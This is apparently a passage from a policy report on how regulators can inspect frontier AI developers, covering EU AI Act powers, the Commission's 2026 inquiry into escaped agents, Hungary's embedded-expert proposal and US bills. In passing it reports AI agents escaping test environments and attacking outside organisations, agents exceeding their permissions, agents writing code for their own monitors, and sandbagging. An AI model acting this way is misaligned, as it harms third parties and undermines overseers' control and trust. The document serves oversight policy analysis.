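Officials normally begin with documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, they can ask a developer for the records the EU AI Act requires it to keep, and for any additional information they need to judge whether it is complying. They must state the purpose of the request, specify the information they require and set a deadline. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system.

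An official who becomes suspicious after reading one answer can send another request. If she learns that a developer's monitors flagged 40 attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, she can ask for the logs of all 40, provided they bear on compliance. California's officials cannot insist on this. An official with this power still has to specify what she wants, so she needs some reason to look at those logs. European drug regulators had a similar power over patient-level data and seldom used it.

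If the documents are not enough, officials can examine the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. The second ground is especially useful for unanticipated problems because officials do not have to suspect that the company has broken a rule. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it starts an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry it out.

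The act mentions access to source code and access through programming interfaces, which software uses to send questions to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further by letting officials request the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can also request every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company may not impose technical restrictions that materially hinder the evaluation.

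The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. If the developer could see each question, it would learn what worried the evaluators and could fix that one fault or prepare an explanation before they finished.

These powers cover the model and the machines it runs on, but the regulation's list of possible access does not include interviewing staff or attending meetings. An evaluator could establish that a monitor detects a forbidden action without learning that nobody reads its warnings. Officials could ask about this in writing, or in the "structured dialogue" that the act allows before a formal request, but the company would choose who answered. Each decision to request access must also specify its components and conditions, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. An evaluator who finds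 something unrelated may need a new decision to investigate it.

Once officials have found a problem, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer to comply with the rules, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced even if the developer has broken no rule, as long as an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Regulators needed the same kind of discretion to deal with the 364-day credit lines. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding.

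In an emergency, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence that the developer has infringed the act, so a new danger may not be enough if the developer has broken no rule. Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer's information was incomplete or misleading, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly.

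On paper, European Commission officials can notice a possible problem, investigate it, test the company's explanation and act on what they find. No other AI law now in force in these jurisdictions gives officials as much power. Nobody yet knows how well these powers work, because the Commission has barely begun to use them.

### The first European inquiry

In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had escaped from testing environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its model Claude had attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected anyone in the EU. Formal proceedings could open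 in December or January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. But a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

As far as the public knows, the Commission has used only its power to ask questions. The companies had disclosed the incidents before it asked, so the inquiry will show whether European officials can pursue a problem that companies have disclosed, but not whether they can find one that nobody has told them about.

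EU regulators may not be able to pursue the matter very far, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents occurred during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the act covers such failures. If it doesn't, the EU can obtain employee-level access to a finished model but has a much weaker claim to see how the company behaved while developing it.

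### Hungary's plan for experts inside laboratories

Hungary has proposed to close this gap. In October 2026, its government published an informal discussion paper on international rules for AI. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that one proposal is a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of experts from across the EU. The team could join the work while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks and intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping development. Hungary's minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He argued that voluntary promises by AI companies are not enough and that governments need to take up these initiatives.

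FAST's experts could see the work as it happened and act on what they saw, the two powers that make bank supervision effective. They would not have to wait for an incident report or know which document to request. The company also could not stop inviting them after an unwelcome finding, which is the pressure METR described at OpenAI.

Jurisdiction is the hardest question, because the leading American developers do most of their work outside Europe, where EU officials cannot simply enter a building. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in its market, but a developer might then release its models in Europe late or not at all, and the American government might object to foreign officials inside the country's most valuable laboratories. A law would have to settle these questions, which a discussion paper can leave open.

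### Three proposals in the US Congress

The federal government has no comparable law for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

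Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have to use evaluations, rather than a list of rules, to decide whether a model was dangerous. The regulator could then exercise judgment about unanticipated problems, but a company that disagreed could complain that it had broken no rule.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. This would give officials a strong way to follow up, because they could withhold approval until the company answered their questions, as the FDA does with new drugs. Approval at release is less useful for dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally. It would not have stopped agents from escaping during a test.

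The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its evaluators would have the best chance of noticing something no one had asked about, if they could talk freely to staff and read internal records. The liability rule might help them indirectly by giving companies a financial reason to look for faults. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and the industry's models change every few months.

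The White House has not published its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, so outsiders cannot tell what reviewers see, whether they may ask for more, or what happens if they find a fault. Companies can turn down voluntary reviews. One developer has reportedly refused to submit a model to the UK AI Security Institute, which cannot legally require it to.

### Objections to giving officials more access

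The most serious objection to giving officials more access is that they could leak more, including a model's weights. The EU regulation requires the Commission to consider whether outside experts have adequate security before it appoints them, and the experts must keep what they see confidential. Officials can reduce the risk further by examining a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

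This solution conflicts with the power to switch off logging. Companies use records of who has accessed the weights to detect theft, so an evaluation without logs protects the evaluators' questions but makes the model less secure. The regulation allows logging to be disabled only to the extent necessary. A sensible compromise would be to keep a record of access to the weights but seal it until the evaluation ends, with the company committing to its contents in the meantime.

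Trade secrets are easier to protect than weights, and the laws already contain provisions to protect them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state may still share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Sharing the reports more widely increases the risk of a leak, but also the chance that someone will recognise a pattern. As in bank supervision, however, secrecy prevents the public from judging whether officials have done their job.

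Some critics worry more about who controls the evaluators. A government with staff inside every laboratory could delay a disfavoured company's model or overlook a friendly company's faults. Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026) reported in November that the American government's AI safety body had been left without a head while moving closer to the White House. All three proposals in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may struggle to create a more independent agency. Published reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would help a company that officials treated unfairly, but they would do much less to protect the public from overly lenient decisions, because the favoured company would not appeal.

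Officials may also lack the knowledge to use what they receive. In California and Illinois, reports go to agencies that mainly handle emergencies such as fires and floods. A person trained for that work can check that a summary arrived on time, but may not realise that it omits, for example, agents that write code for the company's own monitoring software. Greater access does not solve this problem, as the British sandbagging game showed.

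In judging whether an outside expert is independent, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable safeguard against conflicts of interest, and a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. But few organisations know how to examine a frontier developer from the inside. Four of them supply OpenAI's embedded evaluators, and their agreements with the company may count against them. From 2028, Illinois will also need qualified auditors for every large developer each year.
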